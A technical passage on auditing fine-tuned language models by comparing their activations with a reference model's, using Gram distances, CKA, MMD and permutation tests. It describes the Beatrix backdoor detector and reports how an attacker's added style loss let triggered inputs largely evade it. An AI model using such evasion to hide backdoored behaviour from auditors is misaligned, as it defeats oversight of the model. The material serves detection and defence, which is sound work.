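Huang and Gupta (2020), in *Style is a Distribution of Features*, make the same point with one distribution concentrated at all ones and another at all minus ones. They suggest this explains why the method of Gatys and colleagues works significantly worse on a version of VGG-19 with batch normalisation. Batch normalisation gives features a mean of zero, which they believe makes the two images' features more likely to fall on opposite sides of the origin. This explanation is plausible, but they don't test it separately from the other effects of batch normalisation.

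Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to flip the sign of every activation in a layer, but it could flip some of them. Suppose one feature is $+1$ on prompts that the reference model answers and $-1$ on prompts that it refuses, with equally many of each, and fine-tuning sets it to $+1$ on all of them. The feature's mean square is 1 before and after. If the other features average zero over the refused prompts, the Gram matrix doesn't change. But the feature's mean rises from 0 to 1 and its variance drops from 1 to 0, so the mean distance and CORAL would both detect the change.

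A simple fix is to append a constant 1 to every activation. The enlarged Gram matrix, divided by $n$, has an extra row containing the mean, and two such matrices are equal only if the means and covariances are equal. But an auditor who reports the mean distance and a covariance distance already has this information, so gains little from an ordinary Gram distance.

### The other Gram matrix: centered kernel alignment

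Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is easy to confuse with a Gram distance because both compare matrices of inner products. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), which counts CKA among the most widely used measures for comparing networks, even calls CKA's matrices Gram matrices. But CKA uses $XX^\top$, while a Gram distance uses $X^\top X$. An entry of $X^\top X$ multiplies two features and sums over inputs, while an entry of $XX^\top$ multiplies the activations of two inputs and sums over features, so it measures how similar the model's representations of those inputs are. With 200 texts and 1,152 features, $X^\top X$ is 1,152 by 1,152 and $XX^\top$ is 200 by 200.

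Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA for comparing neural networks. After subtracting the mean of each column, they take the cosine similarity between the two models' example-by-example matrices. With $X$ for one model and $Y$ for the other, this simplifies to

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

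CKA lies between 0 and 1. The product $Y^\top X$ multiplies each row of one matrix by the same row of the other, so both models must run on the same inputs in the same order. For example, suppose a reference model gives four texts the activations $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and fine-tuning swaps the first two. The points are the same, so the Gram distance is zero, but CKA falls from 1 to 0.5.

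Other changes have the opposite effect:

| Change from reference to fine-tuned model | Gram distance | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the four texts exchange activations | 0 | 0.5 |
| Every activation reverses its sign | 0 | 1 |
| Every activation doubles | above 0 | 1 |
| The same vector is added to every activation | usually above 0 | 1 |
| The coordinates are rotated or reordered | usually above 0 | 1 |

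Rotation has no effect on CKA because it preserves the inner products between inputs. The two models can even have different numbers of features, as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out. Kornblith and colleagues used these properties to match corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starting weights. They chose not to make CKA invariant to every invertible linear map, because a measure with that invariance would give essentially every pair of models the same score when there are at least as many features as inputs.

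CKA can also compare one network before and after further training, as *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) mentions. It would be the better choice if a supplier had relabelled the coordinates. But like CORAL, it ignores any shift in the mean, so it cannot be the only measure of drift.

### Higher orders

An ordinary Gram matrix contains only second moments. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, extended it by raising each activation to a power $p$ before multiplying, then taking the $p$-th root of each entry to restore the scale:

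$$G^{(p)}_{ij} = \Bigl(\sum_k F_{ik}^{\,p}\,F_{jk}^{\,p}\Bigr)^{1/p}$$

Higher powers give more weight to strong activations. If one feature equals 2 at two positions and another equals 0 at the first and 2.83 at the second, both have a diagonal entry of 8 at order 1. At order 2 the entries are 5.7 and 8, so the matrix distinguishes a steady response from a concentrated one. But raising the order doesn't fix the sign failure, because $(-a)^p(-b)^p = a^p b^p$ for every $p$.

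Sastry and Oore use Gram matrices to detect images unlike those a classifier was trained on. Their method needs no examples of such images. For each class, they record the smallest and largest value of every Gram entry over the training images, at orders 1 to 10 and at many layers. A new image gets a penalty for each entry outside the range for its predicted class, in proportion to how far outside the entry lies. They add the penalties within each layer, divide by the layer's typical total on validation images, and sum the results over layers.

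They stopped at order 10 to avoid numerical overflow, in a network whose largest activations were about 6.5. Language models would overflow at lower orders. If a coordinate has the value 1,000, its diagonal entry at order 7 involves the fourteenth power, $10^{42}$, which is too large for an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number.

### Beatrix: Gram matrices against backdoors

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents Beatrix, a well-developed method that uses Gram matrices to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and activates with a trigger. In the simplest case, the trigger is a fixed pattern, such as a sticker that makes a classifier read any traffic sign as a speed limit. Ma and colleagues focused on a harder case, in which a second network generates a different trigger for every image, leaving little for defences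 that search for one common pattern to find.

The detector examines one input at a time, in four steps:

1. It computes Gram matrices of several orders from the activations at one layer, and joins their entries into a long vector.
2. From about 30 clean images per class, it takes the median of each entry and the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few bad samples hardly affect.
3. It penalises each entry of a new input that lies more than ten such deviations from the median for the predicted class, and averages the penalties.
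4. It flags the input if the average exceeds a threshold, for example one that 95% of clean images stay below.

A further stage identifies the class that the attacker targeted. It splits the images assigned to each class into those that the detector flagged and those that it did not, then measures the distance between the two groups' activations with a regularised MMD, a version suited to small samples of unequal size. A class with an unusually large distance probably contains both genuine members and images with the attacker's trigger.

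Ma and colleagues tested this stage on 43 classifiers of German traffic signs, each with a backdoor aimed at a different class. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of infected classes found with the share of alarms that were correct. Beatrix scored 91.1%, which corresponds to finding 41 of the 43 infected classes and raising six false alarms. The abstract compares this with 36.9% for the state of the art, which is the score of SCAn, a method that models activations as Gaussian. Another earlier method, MNTD, scored 69.4% in the same table. That score isn't directly comparable because MNTD only judges whether a whole model is infected, but citing only SCAn's score overstates Beatrix's lead over earlier methods.

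When the trigger was the same for every image, Beatrix scored 96.8% and SCAn 96.2%, so the advantage of Gram matrices appeared almost entirely with input-specific triggers. Ma and colleagues explain that SCAn relies on a difference in means, which such triggers make much smaller, while Gram matrices also reflect the covariance. But their formula adds the contributions of the mean and the covariance, so a change in one can still cancel a change in the other, as Risser and colleagues describe.

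The detector scored 99.8% on single inputs for traffic signs and 97.2% for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. It needed only orders 1 to 4. *A Multi-Scale Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermoscopic Images* (2023) later used order 1 alone to flag unfamiliar skin images. It builds on Sastry and Oore's method, not on Beatrix.

The results on text were weaker. Ma and colleagues put backdoors into toxic-comment classifiers built on BERT, an early transformer. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean comments, Beatrix caught 89.8% of comments whose trigger was a few lookalike characters and 75.2% of those whose trigger was a generated sentence at the end. These experiments were small and used a classifier with two possible answers, so they provide little evidence about models that write free text.

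Ma and colleagues also tested their detector against an attacker who knows how it works. They added a style loss to the attacker's training, which pulls the Gram matrices of triggered images towards those of clean ones. At a strong setting on CIFAR-10, the detector caught only 14.0% of triggered images with 1% false alarms, but the model's accuracy on clean images fell to 69.5%, which would make the attack conspicuous. A moderate setting is more worrying because detection fell to 51.7% while the trigger still worked 94.6% of the time and accuracy on clean images stayed at 89.8%, compared with 93.9% for the ordinary backdoored model.

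Beatrix, a 2022 method for classifiers, compares inputs within one model rather than a fine-tuned model with its parent. An auditor could adapt it by computing the normal range of each Gram entry from the reference model's activations, text by text, and then measuring how far the fine-tuned model's entries fall outside that range. The Gram matrix of each order has as many distinct entries as a covariance matrix. To reduce that number, Sastry and Oore kept only the sum of each row, which changed their detection results by less than 0.5%. But a language model's activations are signed, so positive and negative entries could cancel within a row. The ranges would also need to be recalibrated, because in Beatrix they describe how clean inputs vary within an unchanged model, and a harmless fine-tune can push many entries outside them at once.

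## Maximum mean discrepancy as a distance and as a test

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a family of distances, one for each choice of kernel. The family includes the mean distance and the Gram distance, as well as others that detect differences these two miss. MMD also comes with a test, which estimates how often two samples from the same distribution would lie at least as far apart as the two observed samples. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) sets out both the distance and the test in the form that later work uses.

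### Kernels and mean embeddings

A kernel $k(x,y)$ scores how similar two activations are. A score counts as a kernel if it equals an inner product after some feature map $\varphi$ has turned each activation into a vector of features:

$$k(x,y) = \langle \varphi(x), \varphi(y) \rangle$$

For example, if an activation is a single number and $\varphi(x) = (x, x^2)$, the kernel is $xy + x^2y^2$.

The mean embedding of a distribution is the average of $\varphi(x)$ over that distribution, written $\bar\varphi$ below. In the example it consists of the mean and the mean square, so two distributions with the same mean and different variances have different mean embeddings. MMD is the distance between the mean embeddings of the two models' activations. Multiplying out its square gives

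$$\text{MMD}^2 = \lVert \bar\varphi_{\text{ref}} - \bar\varphi_{\text{ft}} \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are independent activations of the reference model, and $y$ and $y'$ are independent activations of the fine-tuned one. The squared distance is the average similarity within the reference model, plus the average similarity within the fine-tuned model, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If the distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the distance is zero. The last expression contains only kernel values, so an auditor never has to compute $\varphi$, which may have infinitely many features.

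The MMD gets its name from an equivalent definition. *A Practical Introduction to Kernel Discrepancies* (Schrab, 2025) shows that the MMD is the largest difference between a function's means under the two distributions, over all functions in the kernel's function space with norm at most 1.

### Estimating MMD from samples

With $n$ activations from the reference model and $m$ from the fine-tuned one, the simplest estimate averages the kernel over all pairs:

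$$\text{MMD}_b^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j)$$

On independent samples, this estimate is too high on average because the two within-model sums include each activation's comparison with itself, and an activation usually resembles itself more than it does others. Gretton and colleagues also give an unbiased estimate, which can be negative. It leaves out the terms $k(x_i,x_i)$ and $k(y_j,y_j)$ and divides the remaining sums by $n(n-1)$ and $m(m-1)$.

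The unbiased formula is wrong when both models run on the same texts. If the models are identical, the biased estimate is exactly zero, but the unbiased one is slightly negative, because only the cross-model sum still includes terms that pair a text with itself. For equal sample sizes, Gretton and colleagues give a variant that also drops these terms, $k(x_i,y_i)$. This variant is zero for identical models, so it suits a paired audit better.

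All these estimates need a kernel value for every pair of activations, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the sample size. With 10,000 texts per model and one activation of 1,152 numbers per text, the kernel takes about $10^{12}$ arithmetic operations. This is small compared with the roughly $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations needed to run a model with a billion parameters on the same texts, if each has 100 tokens. If the auditor stacks the activations from all 100 tokens of every text, there are 10,000 times as many pairs, and the kernel becomes a major part of the computation.

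Gretton and colleagues offer a faster estimate that uses each activation only once and takes time proportional to the sample size. It is noisier, so they recommend it when data are plentiful and computing time is limited. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) instead approximates the kernel matrix from a subset of the points.

### Gram matching as a special case

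Li and colleagues proved that matching Gram matrices amounts to minimising MMD with the kernel $k(x,y) = (x^\top y)^2$. They expand the style loss and reorder its sums, but the feature map gives a shorter proof. Let $\varphi(x) = xx^\top$, the matrix of all products of two coordinates, and treat it as one long vector. The inner product of two such vectors is

$$\sum_{a,b} (x_a x_b)(y_a y_b) = \Bigl(\sum_a x_a y_a\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_b x_b y_b\Bigr) = (x^\top y)^2$$

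The average of $xx^\top$ over the $n$ rows of $X_{\text{ref}}$ is $X_{\text{ref}}^\top X_{\text{ref}}/n$. The mean embedding is thus the Gram matrix divided by the number of rows, and

$$\text{MMD}_b^2 = \Bigl\lVert \tfrac{1}{n}X_{\text{ref}}^\top X_{\text{ref}} - \tfrac{1}{m}X_{\text{ft}}^\top X_{\text{ft}} \Bigr\rVert_F^2$$

For a layer with $d$ features, the style loss is this number divided by $4d^2$.

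A small example confirms the identity. Let the reference activations be $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the fine-tuned ones $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$. Both means are $(0.5, 0.5)$, so the mean distance is zero. The Gram matrices, divided by 2, are

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

They differ by 0.5 in two entries, so the squared distance is $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$. For the kernel calculation, average $(x^\top y)^2$ over four pairs each time:

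- Within the reference model, the values are 1, 0, 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5.
- Within the fine-tuned model, they are 4, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 1.
- Between the models, they are 1, 0, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.5.

The result is $0.5 + 1 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, the same as before. The unbiased estimate for these four activations is $-1$, which shows how unreliable the estimator is with two samples per model.

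Li and colleagues tried other kernels for style transfer. With the linear kernel $x^\top y$, the feature map is the identity, so MMD is the distance between the mean activations. They found the pictures comparable to those from Gram matching, though with thicker strokes where the upper layers determined the texture. They conclude that style transfer doesn't need products of features. Their conclusion is based on how the pictures look, so it gives an auditor no reason to ignore correlations between features.

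Expanding the square in their polynomial kernel $(x^\top y + c)^2$ shows that its squared MMD equals the Gram distance plus $2c$ times the squared distance between the means. With $c = 1$, this is the same as appending a constant 1 to every activation and then computing the Gram distance.

### Kernels that can detect any difference

A polynomial kernel of degree two compares only means and second moments. A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different mean embeddings, so that MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical. The most common example is the Gaussian kernel

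$$k(x,y) = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{\lVert x-y \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Bigr)$$

where the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets the distance at which two activations stop counting as similar. The Gaussian kernel can detect any difference because it contains products of every order. Up to factors that depend on $x$ or $y$ alone, it equals $\exp(x^\top y/\sigma^2)$, whose power series has terms proportional to $x^\top y$, $(x^\top y)^2$, $(x^\top y)^3$ and so on.

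The table gives the squared MMD for three changes: the example above, the sign reversal that did not show up in the Gram matrix, and the change from standard Gaussian features to features that take only the values $+1$ and $-1$. The Gaussian kernel has $\sigma = 1$.

| Kernel | (1,0), (0,1) become (1,1), (0,0) | (2,1), (1,2) reverse their signs | Gaussian features become ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^\top y$ | 0 | 18 | 0 |
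| $(x^\top y)^2$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| $(x^\top y+1)^2$ | 0.5 | 36 | 0 |
| Gaussian | 0.155 | 1.37 | 0.049 |

Only the Gaussian kernel detects all three. Its values are numerically smaller than the others, but values from different kernels have different units and are not directly comparable. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) points out that multiplying a kernel by a constant multiplies the squared MMD by the same constant.

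The guarantee applies to the true distributions, but an auditor has only samples. Gretton and colleagues show that no test is guaranteed to detect every difference at a fixed sample size. In their example, $m^2$ points are drawn from a continuous distribution, and a second distribution is defined as uniform over those points. More than 60% of the time, a sample of size $m$ from the second distribution contains no repeats and looks exactly like a sample from the first. Any claim about what an audit would have detected therefore depends on assumptions about how the distributions differ.

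### Bandwidth

A Gaussian kernel works poorly if its bandwidth $\sigma$ is far too small or too large. If $\sigma$ is tiny, every activation is similar only to itself. Schrab notes that the biased estimate then approaches $1/n + 1/m$ and the unbiased one approaches zero, whatever the two distributions are. If $\sigma$ is huge, all activations count as similar and the squared MMD approaches $\lVert \mu_{\text{ft}} - \mu_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2/\sigma^2$, so it measures little more than the difference in means. The means agree in the table's last column, where raising $\sigma$ from 1 to 10 reduces the squared MMD from 0.049 to about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$.

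Most people set $\sigma$ to the median distance between activations pooled from both models. Gretton and colleagues use this median heuristic as a compromise between the two extremes. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, call it a safe choice in many circumstances but find little theory to explain why. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) derives that the squared bandwidth is about twice the total variance. For 1,152 features of variance 1, that gives $\sigma \approx 48$. Some formulas omit the 2 in the kernel's denominator, so an auditor should report the formula along with the bandwidth.

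Coordinates with a large variance dominate the distance $\lVert x-y \rVert$ and therefore the kernel, so standardising by the reference model's values matters here too. But the Gaussian kernel never exceeds 1, which limits the influence of a few extreme rows. If fine-tuning changes the activations on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the inputs, the squared MMD can be at most $2\varepsilon^2$. Massive activations at one token in 100 can contribute at most 0.0002, whereas they can dominate CORAL. The same limit makes a new behaviour on 1% of the audit inputs hard to detect, however drastic it is.

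### Why many features weaken the test

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a given difference. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, warn against judging power by the accuracy of the estimate. The error in the estimated squared MMD has a bound that shrinks as the sample grows and doesn't depend on the number of features. But the true squared MMD can shrink as features are added, so even a precise estimate may be indistinguishable from zero.

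They simulated two Gaussian distributions whose means differed by 1 in a single coordinate, then added coordinates in which the distributions were identical. Power fell at every bandwidth they tried, though the median heuristic gave the best results. In a similar experiment with heavier-tailed Laplace distributions and a Laplace kernel, much larger bandwidths worked better. Reddi and colleagues argue that some earlier simulations seemed to show steady power only because they shifted every coordinate, which makes the problem easier with each added coordinate.

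A calculation shows how large the loss can be. Suppose that fine-tuning shifts one feature by one standard deviation, each model runs on a separate set of 50 texts, and the test allows 5% false alarms. If the layer has 10 independent features, a test of the distance between mean activations detects the shift about 96% of the time. With 1,152 features, it detects the shift about 13% of the time, because the unchanged features add noise. A Gaussian kernel has much the same problem. At the median bandwidth and with 1,152 features, nearly all kernel values lie close to 0.61, and the shift produces a squared MMD of only 0.00026. Even with 200 texts per model, the upward bias of $\text{MMD}_b^2$ is about fifteen times that.

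The test can still detect a difference in high dimension if the difference involves many features. Gretton and colleagues compared samples of 25 gene-activity profiles from healthy and tumour tissue, each with 12,600 measurements. Their test, with a threshold set by resampling the pooled data, missed the difference only 1% of the time. Fine-tuning often shifts many coordinates, so an audit may resemble this case more than the simulations. The loss of power matters most when a change is confined to a few features.

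### The permutation test, step by step

An estimated MMD is hard to interpret without knowing what values chance alone would produce. The permutation test finds out by shuffling. If both samples come from the same distribution, the labels "reference" and "fine-tuned" are arbitrary, and any other assignment of the labels was equally likely. For independent samples, with one activation per text, the steps are:

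1. Compute the MMD between the two samples.
2. Pool all $n + m$ activations, shuffle them, and label the first $n$ as reference and the rest as fine-tuned.
3. Compute the MMD between these two relabelled groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example $B = 999$.
5. Compute the p-value from the number of shuffles whose MMD was at least as large as the original one:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffled MMD} \geq \text{original MMD}\}}{1 + B}$$

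The auditor declares a difference if $p$ is at most the chosen false-alarm rate, such as 0.05. The added 1 counts the original labelling as one of the possible labellings and prevents a p-value of zero. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 0.001. *Modelling phylogeny in 16S rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022) uses a formula with the same added 1 to compare samples of bacterial genes.

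The example with four activations is small enough to try every division into two pairs. With the kernel $(x^\top y)^2$, the original division gave 0.5, and the other two each give 1.5. All three values are at least 0.5, so $p = 1$, and these samples provide no evidence of a difference even though their Gram matrices differ.

The test calculates the kernel values only once, since a shuffle changes only which of them count as within-model and which as cross-model. For a Gaussian kernel and equal sample sizes, the biased and unbiased estimates give exactly the same p-value, because the sum of all kernel values stays fixed and both estimates rank the shuffles by the cross-model sum alone. Reddi and colleagues also found no perceivable difference in power between the two.

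Gretton and colleagues also derived thresholds that are valid for any distribution and need no shuffling, but these are very conservative. On the tissue data, the tests that used them failed to detect the difference every time.

A large p-value doesn't establish that the distributions are close. That would take an equivalence test.

### Shuffling whole texts

Shuffling is valid only if each item could equally well have received either label. Individual tokens don't meet this condition, because tokens from one text resemble each other and all came from the same model. Suppose each model runs on its own 50 texts of 200 tokens, and two tokens from the same text have a correlation of 0.1 in every feature. Even if the models are identical, the squared distance between their means will average about 21 times what independent tokens would give. Shuffling tokens one by one breaks up the texts, so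 the shuffled distances are close to those of independent tokens. The original distance is then much larger than the shuffled ones, and the test falsely reports that the models differ.

An auditor can fix this by keeping all tokens of a text together and shuffling whole texts. The similarity of two texts can be defined as the average kernel value over all pairs of tokens, one from each text. Gretton and colleagues discuss such averages as kernels between sets. Using them here gives every text the same weight, whatever its length. The similarity matrix has one row per text, so 200 texts per model give a 400-by-400 matrix, and each shuffle takes almost no time.

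Texts can also depend on one another. If an auditor generates ten versions of each prompt from a template, the permutation test has to reassign all ten versions of a prompt together.

### When both models read the same texts

Running both models on the same texts changes the valid shuffle again. It breaks Gretton and colleagues' assumption that the two samples are independent, because each reference activation now has a partner in the fine-tuned model. The auditor should keep the partners together and toss a coin for each text to decide whether the two models' activations swap labels. For stacked tokens, one toss applies to all the tokens in a text.

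Swapping activations only within each text gives the test much more power. Suppose a feature has standard deviation 1 across 100 texts, and fine-tuning adds exactly 0.1 to it on every text. If the auditor shuffles all 200 activations freely, the difference between the group means has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so a difference of 0.1 is unremarkable. If the auditor instead randomly swaps the two activations for each text, the difference is an average of 100 values of $+0.1$ or $-0.1$. This average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the original difference is ten standard deviations from zero.

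A shift of 0.001 on every text would be just as significant, so a paired test can give a tiny p-value even when the drift is negligible. The auditor also needs to report the MMD.

Swapping the two models' activations on a text gives an exact test if, under the null hypothesis, the swap leaves the joint distribution of the pair unchanged. This condition is stronger than equal activation distributions. For example, fine-tuning could give texts of type A the activations that type B had, type B those of type C, and type C those of type A. If there are equally many texts of each type, the two models have the same activation distribution, but swapping changes the joint distribution. The false alarm rate is then only approximately right, though it becomes more accurate with more texts.

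### Learned kernels and the data split

A kernel that gives more weight to the features that fine-tuning changed can recover some of the power lost to high dimension. To find such a kernel, an auditor can try several bandwidths, learn a weight for each feature, or train a small network and apply a Gaussian kernel to its outputs. The ratio of the estimated squared MMD to its standard error is a better criterion for comparing kernels than the raw MMD, which changes when the kernel is rescaled and relates less closely to power.

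Choosing the kernel on the same data used for the test causes false alarms. If an auditor tries 20 kernels on two identical distributions at a 5% level and the results are independent, the auditor will find a significant difference with at least one kernel 64% of the time. *A Witness Two-Sample Test* (2021) describes the usual solution, which is to optimise the kernel on a training set and run the test on separate data. In a language-model audit, all activations from a given text, for both models, must go in the same part of the split.

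The split leaves fewer texts for the test, so a learned kernel has to be good enough to make up for the loss. The auditor can also use all the texts for both purposes and repeat the kernel search in every shuffle. This is valid, but the search can take 1,000 times as much computing. Schrab describes a compromise that takes less computing, which combines the estimates from a handful of bandwidths into one statistic. The median heuristic needs no split, because it uses the pooled activations without their labels and a shuffle doesn't change the pool.

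A learned kernel may also stop being characteristic. If the network maps two different activations to the same output, no kernel applied to its outputs can distinguish them. The test is then sensitive to the kinds of change in the training texts but may miss others completely.

### Finding the activations behind the distance

When the test reports a difference, an auditor will want to know which inputs cause it. The function that attains the maximum in the definition of MMD helps to find them. Gretton and colleagues call it the witness function, and up to a constant factor its estimate is

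$$w(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i k(x_i,t) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_j k(y_j,t)$$

The function $w$ is positive at an activation $t$ that resembles the reference model's activations more than the fine-tuned model's, and negative when the reverse holds. The average of $w$ over the reference activations minus its average over the fine-tuned ones equals $\text{MMD}_b^2$, so each activation contributes a specific amount to this total.

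In the four-activation example with the kernel $(x^\top y)^2$, $w$ is 0 at $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$, and $-1$ at $(1,1)$. It averages 0 over the base activations and $-0.5$ over the fine-tuned ones, and the difference is again the distance of 0.5. The whole distance comes from the fine-tuned activation $(1,1)$, where both features are active together. With the Gaussian kernel, all four activations contribute equally, so the ranking of activations depends on the kernel, as the distance does.

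Gretton and colleagues plot the witness function for a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance. The function is negative in the centre and the tails, where the Laplace distribution has more mass, and positive in between. An auditor can't plot a function of 1,152 features this way, but can sort the texts by $w$ and read those at both ends. If the texts with the most negative values are mostly requests for medical advice, for instance, the auditor has a specific change in behaviour to check.

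The auditor should estimate $w$ on one set of texts and sort a different set, because each activation used in the estimate adds $k(x_i,x_i)/n$ to its own score. With a Gaussian kernel and 200 texts, this addition is 0.005, which is larger than the squared MMD of 0.00026 in the earlier example with one shifted feature. Some text will also rank highest by chance even if the models are identical, so a pattern among the extreme texts needs to be confirmed on new ones.

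## Running an audit: inputs, layers, baselines and thresholds

A distance between activations means little until the auditor has decided which texts to run, where in the models to look, and what other distances to compare it with. A workable order is:

1. Write down the behaviour of concern and what would count as a change in it.
2. Choose audit inputs on which the behaviour would appear, and others on which it would not.
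3. Fix the exact tokens that both models read.
4. Choose the layers and token positions.
5. Decide whether to keep every token or pool them into one activation per text.
6. Normalise all activations with the reference model's statistics.
7. Compute the distances.
8. Compare them with the distances for repeated runs of the reference model and for control fine-tunes, which are models fine-tuned from the same reference without changing the behaviour.
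9. Read the inputs that contribute most to any large distance.

The auditor should settle the first six steps before computing any distance for the suspect model. Otherwise, they could easily keep adjusting the layer or the inputs until a distance looks alarming.

### Choosing the inputs

Whether the model still refuses to help with making weapons is a question specific enough to guide the choice of texts for an audit. Whether the model has changed at all is a poor question, since nearly every fine-tune changes the activations. The auditor might collect 200 requests for help with making weapons, 200 harmless chemistry questions of similar length and wording, and 200 unrelated texts, and compute a separate distance for each group. Pooling the groups would dilute a change confined to one of them. If only the weapons requests produce different activations, the squared MMD over all 600 texts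 is a ninth of its value on those 200.

The choice of texts can decide whether a test finds anything. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applies MMD to generated text instead of activations. In one comparison, its test detected 8-bit rounding of a model's weights in every trial with French Wikipedia prompts, but in only 11% of trials with English ones. No set of ordinary texts will reveal a behaviour that appears only with an unknown trigger.

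### Fixing the text

Chat models receive a prompt inside a template, which adds role markers and often a system prompt. Two models can therefore receive different tokens from the same user prompt. Gao and colleagues found that the default template for Llama 3.1 includes the current date, so the same prompt gives different inputs on different days. They compared token counts to check which template each company was using. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) developed methods for checking that a company serves an open model correctly. They tried one of these methods on five companies and found that two diverged from the reference, probably largely because they used an older template.

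After the prompt, both models can read the same answer, or each can write its own. If each writes its own, the distance mixes changed processing with changed text. For mean activations, the two parts add up exactly. Let $\mu_S(T_S)$ be the suspect's mean activation on its own answers, $\mu_R(T_R)$ the reference's mean on its own answers, and $\mu_R(T_S)$ the reference's mean on the suspect's answers:

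$$\mu_S(T_S)-\mu_R(T_R) = \bigl[\mu_S(T_S)-\mu_R(T_S)\bigr] + \bigl[\mu_R(T_S)-\mu_R(T_R)\bigr]$$

The first bracket is the change in processing and the second is the change in text. The auditor can separate them by running the reference model once more, on the suspect's answers.

Differences in text can outweigh all other causes of differences in activations. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran three unmodified language models repeatedly on the same prompts, changing only technical settings such as the batch size (the number of texts a GPU processes together). With activations in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing the batch size changed the 20th token in a quarter of the answers. At the third layer, activations typically differed by about 0.3% of their length when the two runs were processing the same token, and by about 100% when they were processing different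 tokens. A paired comparison of such answers would show a large drift in an unchanged model. Comparing distributions reduces this problem, because both runs produce similar kinds of answers, but it still cannot separate changes in how the model processes text from changes in the text itself.

Giving both models identical text is therefore the better default. Karvonen and colleagues feed the company's answers to their reference model, and an auditor can do the same with the suspect's answers. These may include words that the reference would never have generated, which is useful if the suspect behaves differently only partway through an answer. But if the suspect complies with a harmful request, both models process the same compliant answer, which may make their activations look alike. Measuring at the last token of the prompt avoids this problem because neither model has begun to answer, so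 it is worth measuring both there and within the answer.

### Layers, tokens and normalisation

Khatri recorded activations after the third layer and at 50%, 75% and 100% of each model's depth. A similar spread is suitable when the auditor has no prior reason to prefer a layer. The late layers often change most, but a change that starts in the middle layers is easier to trace there.

Averaging a text's token activations into one avoids treating related tokens as independent, but it dilutes brief changes. Karvonen and colleagues ran into this problem when they simulated a software bug that affected 1% of tokens. For one model, averaging the token scores failed to reveal the bug, but setting every score below the 99.99th percentile to zero before averaging detected it perfectly in batches of 10,000 tokens. An auditor can report both an average and a measure of the largest changes, provided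 that both are calculated the same way for the baselines.

The auditor estimates the reference statistics for normalisation once, on separate texts, and uses the same values for every control and for the suspect.

### Repeated runs of the same model

Running the same model twice on the same text rarely gives identical activations. Computers round after each addition, so a sum depends on the order of its terms, which varies with the batch size, GPU and software. The distance between two such runs measures the numerical noise, and a drift no larger than that is not evidence of fine-tuning.

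Khatri measured this noise at the last token of the prompt. In bfloat16, changing the batch size moved the typical activation by 1.3% of its length in Llama-3.1-8B, 1.0% in Qwen3-8B and 0.5% in Gemma-3-4B. In float16, which keeps three more bits of precision, the change was about eight times smaller in Llama and Qwen. In float32, at least 99.9% of their activations were bit-for-bit identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that, across four models and five sets of problems, the probability of the top token varied roughly 5 to 11 times as much in bfloat16 as in float16 when the batch size changed.

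Float16 cannot represent numbers above 65,504. Gemma-3-4B exceeded that limit, which made every activation that Khatri recorded at three of the four depths unusable. It is safest to run both models in float32 with the same batch size and on the same GPU, if it has enough memory.

On identical text, this noise is small compared with the changes caused by ordinary fine-tuning. Chopra's four harmless fine-tunes changed activations by 20% to 28% of their length. Khatri found no systematic direction in the noise, so it also tends to average out. If the errors on different texts are independent, the noise in a mean over 400 texts is a twentieth of the noise in a single activation.

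Some differences between software packages are much larger. Karvonen and colleagues set their thresholds by pooling correct runs across two types of GPU, one-GPU and four-GPU setups, and two software packages, vLLM and Hugging Face. Their token score measures how much higher the reference model scores its own token than the one the company returned. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, all correct runs averaged close to zero. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, correct Hugging Face runs averaged 0.06, higher than the 0.05 average for a version deliberately degraded with 4-bit weights. That model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, so a small rounding difference could send a token down a different path.

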